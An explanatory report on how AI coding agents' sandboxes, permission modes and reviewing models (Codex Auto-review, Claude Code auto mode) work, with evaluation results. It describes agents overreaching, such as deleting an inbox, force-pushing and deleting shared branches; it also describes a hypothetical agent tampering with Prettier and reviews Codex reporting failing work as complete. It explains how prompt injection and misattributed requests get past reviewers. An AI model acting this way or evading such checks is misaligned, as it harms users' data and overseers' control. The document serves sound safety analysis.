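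Codex's recommended mode also depends on the starting folder. It recommends `workspace-write` only for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and `read-only` for other folders. The Downloads folder in the earlier example probably isn't under version control, so a user who followed the recommendation would see a prompt before Codex deleted the tax documents, but they would still have to work out what the command was going to delete.

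### What the default sandbox leaves open

The default sandbox restricts changes much more than reading. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains that programming tools depend on files all over the computer, so letting them read only the project would break ordinary work. Commands can therefore read most of what the user can, including settings files that contain API keys, which give access to online services. With the network off, a command cannot upload a key it has read, so a user who gives commands unrestricted network access to make downloads easier also removes the main barrier to leaking secrets.

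A few folders inside the project stay read-only. One is `.git`, which holds the project's history and can contain scripts that run automatically. Another is `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. An agent that could edit those settings might loosen its own limits.

Codex can still change most of the project, and some changes can have effects outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that adds harmful code to the project's copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. Version control often ignores the folder that contains Prettier, so the user might not see the change when reviewing the work. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the harmful code runs outside the sandbox.

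The operating system enforces the limits, and the details differ between systems. According to Vaughan, before version 0.150.0 the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when Codex could not tell whether the rules permitted it. Codex now blocks access in such cases.

### Permission profiles

Permission profiles, a newer feature, combine the limits on files and network access in one named policy. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles as a beta feature, but by November OpenAI was presenting them as the way to configure the sandbox. Codex comes with three profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which broadly match the older sandbox modes.

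Users can also write their own profiles, which can mark each path as `read`, `write` or `deny`. A more specific path overrides a broader one, and `deny` takes precedence if two entries apply to the same path. For example, a developer could start from `:workspace` and deny access to all files ending in `.env`, where projects often store passwords. Commands could still edit the rest of the project. Unlike the Claude Code reading rules described earlier, this limit applies to any program a command starts.

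Profiles do not combine with the older settings. If any settings file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the profile. Profiles also cover only commands on the user's own computer. Connected apps, the browser and commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls.

### Auto-review and the desktop app

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second AI model, the reviewing model, decides in place of the user whether to allow requests to go beyond the sandbox. The sandbox stays the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the bug-fixing example, the tests would run as before, while the request to download the package would go to the reviewing model.

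The reviewing model receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the results of relevant commands. It does not see the first model's hidden reasoning. It can allow low- and medium-risk actions, but it can allow high-risk actions only with sufficient authorisation from the user, and it refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the command does not run.

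When the reviewing model refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result in another way. The agent can try something safer or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewing model also checks the retry and may refuse it again.

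*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the default settings. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

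Approving 99% of requests does not show that a reviewing model has good judgement, so OpenAI also tested it on artificial cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, for example by weakening security settings. The reviewing model refused 90.3% of these, which gives a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through) of 9.7%. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection attacks of three kinds. These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewing model. Auto-review does not examine actions inside the sandbox, so it would not catch the change to Prettier.

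The ChatGPT desktop app offers these arrangements as modes. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese edition of the permissions guide, lists "Ask for approval", Auto-review and "Full access". "Ask for approval" uses the default pair of settings and sends approval requests to the user. Auto-review keeps the same sandbox but sends the requests to the reviewing model. "Full access" lets ChatGPT edit any file and use the network without approval.

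At first, the menu contains only "Ask for approval". To use either of the other modes, the user has to enable it in the app's settings, which display a warning that full access greatly increases the risk of data loss and leaks. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu but does not select it or change existing chats.

### Four other harnesses

Zhong and colleagues compared Codex and Claude Code with four other harnesses. The table shows the defaults they reported for those four in 2026. The second and third columns describe each harness's built-in file tools, and the last two describe its controls on shell commands.

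| Harness | Edits inside the project | Access outside the project | Default command rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, but offers to rerun blocked commands without it |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Off unless the user enables it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Off unless the user enables it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |

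Cursor is the most similar to Codex in how it relies on a sandbox for shell commands. Someone who switches from Copilot to OpenCode is no longer asked before edits inside the project and doesn't gain a sandbox, so users can't rely on experience with one tool to predict what another will do without asking.

Copilot has since gained a reviewing model. On 26 October 2026, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in several versions of Copilot, including the one in VS Code. The model reviews Copilot's requests to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. It approves those that are clearly safe and leaves the rest to the user. Codex's reviewing model can refuse requests itself, so Copilot users have more requests to answer, but these should include the ones that most need a person's attention.

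Google announced that it would move consumer users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI on 18 June 2026. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that people with paid API keys can still use Gemini CLI.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

The command rules in the table work by matching text, and so do Codex's. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, in about 4,700 lines of code. Adding more would not solve the problem described earlier, that a command's effect depends on more than its wording. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in `setup.py`, which the agent may have rewritten a minute earlier.

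Reading the program as well as the command would help, but Rice's theorem shows that no general method can always determine from a program's code how it will behave.

A sandbox does not depend on predicting what a program will do. A filter can also avoid such predictions by allowing only a short list of commands known to be harmless, as `untrusted` did, but this brings back prompts for almost everything else.

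Codex still uses text rules to let some commands run outside the sandbox, and a broad rule can remove much of the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with no sandbox or prompts. OpenAI recommends narrower rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests.

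### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction works only if the model remembers it, interprets it correctly and follows it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email inbox although she had told it to confirm with her first. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their accounts. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She said the inbox was so large that the harness condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. If the agent had been able to read emails but not delete them, the lost instruction would have mattered much less.

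Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends similar instructions for dots, ChatGPT's personal assistants, including one never to send an email without approval. The guide also mentions that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet have an enforced check, which requires the user's approval and biometric verification. A dot that lost its instructions might still send an email, but it could not pay through Wallet without that check.

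In an October 2026 experiment, Dhuri compared instructions with enforcement. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small programming projects with permission prompts turned off. Some projects included a rules file, a page of instructions for the agent. Three of the agents also did tasks with a forbidden shortcut, such as an old web route marked "do not use", and the rules file for these tasks included a rule about the shortcut. In most of these tasks, a separate program called a gate blocked requests that were on a fixed list of forbidden ones.

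With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross the boundary in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file changed how often agents tried, but the two attempts made with the file show that an agent can read such a file and still try to cross the boundary.

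Forbidden requests reached the test service in seven of another 45 runs, which had no gate and gave the agents a file with no relevant rules. Because of a mistake in the experiment script, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate on these tasks, so the study cannot show how many forbidden requests the file alone would have prevented. Blocking forbidden requests was also easier than it would be in real use, because Dhuri had built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance.

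In the ordinary programming tasks, agents interpreted the same instructions differently. The rules file required a key that prevents a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice, but it also required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it, while the other three agents followed the task. With the rules file, Codex's average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete despite passing fewer than half of those tests. Dhuri considers Codex's reading defensible because the file also instructed agents to choose the strictest interpretation when a requirement was unclear.

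### When the sandbox gets in the way

Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, and there is some evidence that this leads people to turn them off and lose their protection. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. They argue that repeated offers to run commands without the sandbox push users to disable it altogether. Trębacz and colleagues also describe frustrated Codex users switching to full access. Neither group measured how many people do this.

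In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. At that rate, a request that led to 300 actions would still interrupt the user about 20 times with prompts for the remaining 7%.

Users can reduce the interruptions and keep the sandbox by letting Codex write to one more folder, allowing network access to a few named addresses, or adding narrow rules for commands they use often. OpenAI recommends such changes when Auto-review keeps receiving routine requests. Each change reduces protection somewhat, but much less than full access does.

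For work that needs access the Codex sandbox cannot provide, OpenAI's documentation describes running Codex with full access inside a container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. This protects files outside the container, but a malicious project could still steal anything inside it, including the user's Codex login.

An organisation can also prevent its staff from turning the sandbox off. *Running Codex safely* says OpenAI does this itself. The company's settings allow only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, turn on Auto-review and require approval for unfamiliar web addresses. A company can pay someone to keep the lists of folders and addresses up to date, but a person working alone has to do it themselves, and switching to full access is easier.

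## Claude Code: from asking every time to review by a model

Unlike Codex, Claude Code originally asked before almost every command and file edit, and its sandbox was off unless users turned it on. Since August 2026, a reviewing model has made most approval decisions by default, so users now depend on how well that model identifies what they agreed to.

### Six modes

The table shows the modes as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes them.

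| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the reviewing model approves | Edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project and whatever the reviewing model allows | Claude Code blocks it and tells the agent why |
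| Don't ask | Reading and actions that a rule allows in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still need approval |

Some of the mode names are easy to misread. "Accept edits" mode also lets the agent move, copy and delete files inside the project, including with `rm`. In "Don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user, although the name sounds like permission to go ahead. This mode suits scripts that run when nobody is there to answer.

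Bypass permissions is Claude Code's version of YOLO mode, and Anthropic recommends it only in an isolated environment such as a container. Deny rules still apply, and so does a check for commands that would delete something essential. If the agent proposes `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a `find` command with `-delete` could remove the same files without a prompt.

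In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes an approach before it edits any code. When users accept the plan, they also choose the mode for the work that follows. The options include "Yes, and use auto mode" and one that lets the user approve each edit. Claude Code can also hand parts of a task to subagents. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a main session in accept edits, auto or bypass permissions mode overrides whatever mode the user set for a subagent.

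### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments because the reviewing model might allow some risky actions.

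Five months later, auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment, described in the next section, in which the reviewing model stopped more dangerous commands than people did. On 22 October, Anthropic added that most other Claude apps would make the same change the next week on the same plans.

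According to the November version of Anthropic's documentation, auto is the starting mode on every plan from Claude Code 2.1.283 onward for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. Manual is the starting mode for scripted runs and for sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. An administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

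Anthropic's advice about isolation changed along with the default. By September, its guide did not require isolation for auto mode and described a sandbox or container as an additional defence. The guide still says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A new user who changes no settings therefore starts with neither the routine prompts nor a sandbox.

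### What happens to a proposed action

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action against the user's standing rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule produces a permission prompt. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run without review. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one for every command beginning with `python`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users had created such rules for convenience, and that keeping them would let the most dangerous commands run without the model's review.

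A narrow allow rule can still let a destructive command through. Anthropic's example is a script path or an option that the user did not anticipate when writing the rule. The `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands and sends nearly all such commands to the reviewing model, which slows routine commands.

If no rule applies, the harness allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project. Anthropic reasons that the user can check those edits later through version control. This leaves a gap similar to the one that exposes Codex users to a tampered copy of Prettier. But Claude Code does send edits for review if they change protected files, which include Git's internal data, editor settings, shell startup scripts and most of Claude Code's own configuration.

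Reading is less restricted. The first time the agent uses one of its reading tools outside the project, Claude Code asks the user for permission. If the user agrees to keep allowing such reads, later ones run without a prompt. The reviewing model then has to catch any leak when the agent tries to send the information somewhere.

Most other actions go to the reviewing model, including shell commands that could change something, web requests and edits outside the project. The model first makes a fast yes-or-no check, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the action passes, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides, and Claude Code blocks the action only if it fails this check too. Most actions pass the fast check, so the slower one adds little to the overall cost.

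When the model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. An unattended run has no user to ask, so in the original design it ended when it reached the limit. By September, the harness instead refused the action and let the agent continue.

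### What the reviewing model sees

In the original design, the reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewing model to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Leaving out the results also removed the main route for prompt injection.

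Anthropic tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and results made the reviewing model worse at catching overreach. When it was shown only the tool calls, it let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen combination also has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewing model cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up.

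Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the model what would be lost. The model also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent that often sits in the project folder. A malicious project could use that file to show the model misleading text. The harness already guards against a similar trick by ignoring any rules for the reviewing model in a project's settings files.

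The agent itself still reads the results of its commands, so it remains open to prompt injection. A separate check scans those results first and adds a warning if they appear to contain hostile instructions. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scan, mislead the agent and produce an action that the reviewing model accepts as part of the user's request.

Subagents need extra checks because the main agent writes their instructions, and inside a subagent even a task the user never authorised would look like an order from the user. The reviewing model therefore examines the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions while it works and its report when it finishes.

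### Cleaning up old branches

In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". In Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. It can exist on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

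In auto mode, the command to list the branches would run without review because it changes nothing. The deletion command would go to the reviewing model, which would receive the user's request and the command but not the list of branches. The fast check should flag the command because it deletes branches from a shared server. The slower check would then assess whether the user had authorised that deletion. Anthropic says auto mode would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer.

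The agent could then ask the user what they meant. To authorise the deletion, the user would have to name both the action and its target, for example "delete the branches `old-login` and `old-search` from the server". A reply such as "you can delete branches" should not be enough.

The user's own rules could bypass this protection. Git deletes a branch on a server through `git push`, so a user who had allowed every command beginning with `git push` might have authorised the deletion without realising it. The harness would apply that rule before the reviewing model saw the command. Claude Code offers to remove allow rules that approve destructive commands, but only after the user runs the setup command for auto mode.

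The outcome of the disk-space example depends on what the person wrote. If they asked only to "free some disk space", the command to delete old downloads would conflict with a default rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If they wrote "delete everything in Downloads that is more than 90 days old", they would have authorised that exact action, so the reviewing model would probably allow it and the tax documents would be deleted. The model checks whether the user asked for an action, but a user can ask for one without knowing what it would destroy.

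### What 52 real cases can settle

Anthropic tested the original version on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test | Error measured | After the fast check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
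| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower second check cuts the false-positive rate to about a twentieth but more than doubles the false-negative rate on overreach, because it can only overturn blocks. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because frequent false positives would interrupt long tasks and could lead users to bypass permissions again.

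The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Repeating the test on the same cases would not narrow that range much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few examples of overreach.

The cases may also make the reviewing model look better than it is. They came only from incidents that somebody noticed, and subtler overreach may be harder for both people and models to recognise. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the fast check and choose what the model would see, so performance on other cases would probably be somewhat worse.

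The 17% miss rate applies only to actions that go beyond what the user wanted, which are much rarer than ordinary work. If 10 of every 10,000 actions overreached in this way, then at the reported rates the reviewing model would stop about eight of them and let two through, while also blocking about 40 harmless actions. Roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Users might then start overriding blocks without reading them, much as Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings.

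The figures also come from an early version. The default reviewing model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has rewritten many of the rules. In March, for example, the rules blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but they now allow it unless the content breaks another rule. Anthropic's August article does not include a repeat of the test on the 52 cases, so there is no direct evidence in it that the 17% rate has fallen.

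### A related request is not consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent for the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that others can review before they become part of a project. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. People do sometimes tidy a pull request that way, but the user had not asked for a force-push.

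The model could also treat approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct these mistakes by changing the model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A stricter standard would presumably block more of what users had requested, as happened when the model was given only the tool calls.

The current rules define what counts as consent. Anthropic divides blocked actions into those that nothing can authorise in auto mode, such as sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, and those that the user can authorise with a sufficiently specific request. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The reviewing model has to apply these rules to ordinary conversation, so the error can still occur.

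The model also treats prohibitions as binding. If a user writes "don't push", the model should block pushes until the user lifts the prohibition, even if the agent believes the reason for it no longer applies. However, the prohibition exists only as a message, so unlike a deny rule, it can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did.

*Ajar* (2026) shows that auto mode's verdict can depend heavily on who appears to have made a request. To measure the verdicts, the researchers got the agent to propose particular tool calls by putting instructions in the system prompt, the background text that a model receives before the user's messages. When they moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

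That result fits the rules, since a user who asks for an exact action has authorised it. But people also paste text from web pages, emails and other chatbots into their messages. The reviewing model could treat instructions in that text as the user's own, even if the user had barely read them. The Mac user who ran a command from a stranger's ChatGPT conversation might just as readily have pasted the whole conversation into a coding agent.

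### Tests by two outside companies

Anthropic later hired two companies to attack auto mode and published the results in its August article. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic suggestions for improvement and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

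Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The model caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes imply that it fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over.

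Anthropic does not report how many attacks Apollo used, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge. It also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% rate therefore does not replace the 17% rate from March, which was for an agent that went too far while trying to help.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

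| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewing model | Attacks that succeeded without review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But this is little evidence of how well auto mode's reviewing model works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permissions bypassed, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review cut the success rate by about two thirds. The test is better evidence that these Claude models resist this kind of attack than that Anthropic has the better reviewer.

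The zero result also warrants some caution. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, and if only the 72 scenarios count as separate tests, the upper limit rises to around 4%. Trajectory Labs also developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, and attackers can adapt their methods to a new model.

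Anthropic commissioned the comparison with its competitor. The tests used versions from July, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both agents, so the tests left out the safeguards in the companies' browser tools.

In OpenAI's tests of its own product, described in the previous section, Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach. Anthropic's rate was 17%, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the smaller test, and the two companies used different cases. A miss also has different consequences in the two products. Codex's reviewing model reviews requests to go beyond a sandbox that still limits everything else, whereas in Claude Code without a sandbox, a command that the model wrongly allows can do whatever the user's account can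 do.

### Whether reviewing models respect permission

AmPermBench, a set of tasks independent researchers designed to test how auto mode handles consent, uses deliberately ambiguous requests. It can show what a reviewing model does when the user's wishes are unclear, but its error rates would not apply to ordinary work, where many requests are more specific.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, an agent may issue a refund while somebody has the authority to approve refunds, but not after that authority has been withdrawn. A reviewing model that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half the cases wrong.

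The researchers wrote 50 scenarios with AI assistance. Each scenario had four versions, two with valid permission and two without. Three people with security experience labelled every version, and all three agreed on 186 of the 200. The researchers then tested eight reviewing systems on 160 versions, half of which had valid permission. The eight did not include the reviewers in Claude Code or Codex.

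Two systems made no mistakes. Four others allowed between 6 and 58 of the 80 forbidden actions, and Qwen3Guard did worst, allowing 72. Qwen3Guard looks for harmful content and does not judge permission. A refund contains nothing harmful in itself, so a check for dangerous content is a poor substitute for a check of what the user authorised.

In the tests that produced the perfect scores, each system received a written policy and explicit evidence of who had authorised what. Claude Code's reviewing model has more room for mistakes because it often has to infer permission from a casual request such as "clean up the PR", so the scores do not mean the problem of consent is solved.

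Jing and colleagues also found that a blocked action does not always reflect a judgement by the model. When they asked for a structured explanation with each decision, one model failed to give a usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. The test system blocked those actions, so counting blocks alone would have made the model look cautious. Claude Code also refuses an action when it gets no usable answer. This is safer than allowing the action, but it makes the number of blocks a poor measure of how well the reviewer judges.

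A second reviewer does not necessarily help either. On 1,215 further requests taken from public examples of access rules, the best single model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second reviewer to agree before an action could run removed the one wrong approval but caused 171 more refusals of permitted requests. By contrast, Claude Code blocks an action only if both of Anthropic's checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets through more actions that should be blocked.

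Claude Code users can now replace the default reviewing model with another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna, which Anthropic did not make. Because that test combined Anthropic's rules with a different reviewer, its results cannot confirm or contradict the error rates Anthropic published for its own model.

### Decisions that users keep for themselves

Some teams that use auto mode still reserve certain actions for people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how experienced users do this, but Anthropic chose the customers, so they are not a representative sample. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

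One engineer at the software company Gusto switches from auto mode to accept edits mode when he works on systems that customers depend on, and checks the agent's commands himself. He decides by weighing the time he would save against how bad a mistake could be. Accept edits mode still lets the agent change and delete project files without asking, so it protects the live systems better than it protects the files on his computer.

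Another team at Gusto found that the reviewing model had blocked at least one action in about 10% of the team's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. The reviewing model does intervene fairly often, but someone would have to examine the blocked actions to learn how many were dangerous.

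## A test with 1,053 people and the records of everyday approvals

Anthropic used an experiment and records of how people use Claude Code to defend its decision to make auto mode the default. The experiment is the better evidence because the researchers knew which command each person should have refused.

### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

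Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. This gap is too large to be due to chance. If the sessions are treated as independent tests, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

Dangerous prompts were rare in this experiment, as they are in everyday work. In the earlier app store experiment, more than a third of the permission lists contained something forbidden, so the students had a constant reason to look. A tester who had seen only harmless prompts had much less reason to expect a dangerous one.

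### What a person would add to the model

Anthropic also reported that auto mode caught 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers caught six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

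If a command could run only when both the tester and the model allowed it, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is 800 more than with the tester alone and six more, or about 0.6 percentage points, than with the model alone. To gain those six, the person has to answer every prompt.

The testers did worst on the commands that the model missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the model.

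The benefit also depends on who makes the final decision. With GitHub's assisted permissions for Copilot, for example, the user decides on any request that the model does not classify as clearly safe. If users answered those requests as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the model had caught. They might well do better, because they would see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

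### Attention over a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits earlier research on habituation, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the overall result. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Some may already have developed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work.

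Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had already answered 50 others. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. Unless the timing was random, the group that saw the dangerous prompt later may have included more quick approvers, which would account for part of the fall. The app store experiment is stronger evidence that attention declines, since it followed the same students for three weeks.

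Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one person in seven reads every prompt carefully, or that everyone reads carefully about one time in seven. The difference matters when choosing a default, because a person who reads every prompt might catch more than the model. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

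### Why testers may have approved

A tester may have approved the command without reading it, or read it without understanding what it would do. The tester may also have understood the command and not minded, because the files belonged to somebody else and the tester assumed, correctly, that a research vendor was unlikely to let a test cause real damage. The vendor recorded only the answer, so the experiment measures how often people stop a dangerous command but cannot show how often they fail to understand one. The vendor could have distinguished these explanations by asking testers afterwards what the command would have done.

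There is some evidence that people take more care with their own property. In the 2007 bank experiment, participants who used their own passwords clicked through the warning less often than the group as a whole. An effect of that size would still leave a large gap here, because testers would have had to refuse another 794 commands to match auto mode. On the other hand, the testers might have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

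In a different experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, people who reviewed each action themselves refused far more often. They approved 96 of 238 prompts for overreaching actions, or 40.3%, and refused about 60%. The two experiments used different actions and participants, so their rates do not measure the same skill. But the second result makes it hard to treat 13.6% as a fixed refusal rate for human review.

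It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. Somebody who tests software for a living may rarely type shell commands. Without information about their experience, the result is weak evidence of what an experienced developer would do on a familiar project.

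### Commands that look dangerous

The 89% applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The company has not listed them in its article or said how many different ones it used. If it used only a dozen, the 1,053 sessions tested those same commands repeatedly, and one or two difficult ones could account for most of the model's misses.

Anthropic also gives no result for harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless for work. The March test is somewhat reassuring because the version of auto mode tested then blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but those actions came from Anthropic employees' sessions.

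*Shall We Approve?* addressed this problem by pairing each dangerous task with a "safe twin", a similar task in which the corresponding command did no harm. On one set of tasks, auto mode blocked few commands in either group, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On another set, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. These are not error rates for Anthropic's own reviewing model.

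The researchers blame the misses on judging commands by their text alone, a problem that could also affect Anthropic's model. Their own system gives its reviewer a report of the command's effects. The system blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked the corresponding command in 61.8% of the safe twins.

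Anthropic's 89%, measured on clearly dangerous commands, therefore says little about how often auto mode would save the tax documents in the earlier example.

### Approvals in everyday work

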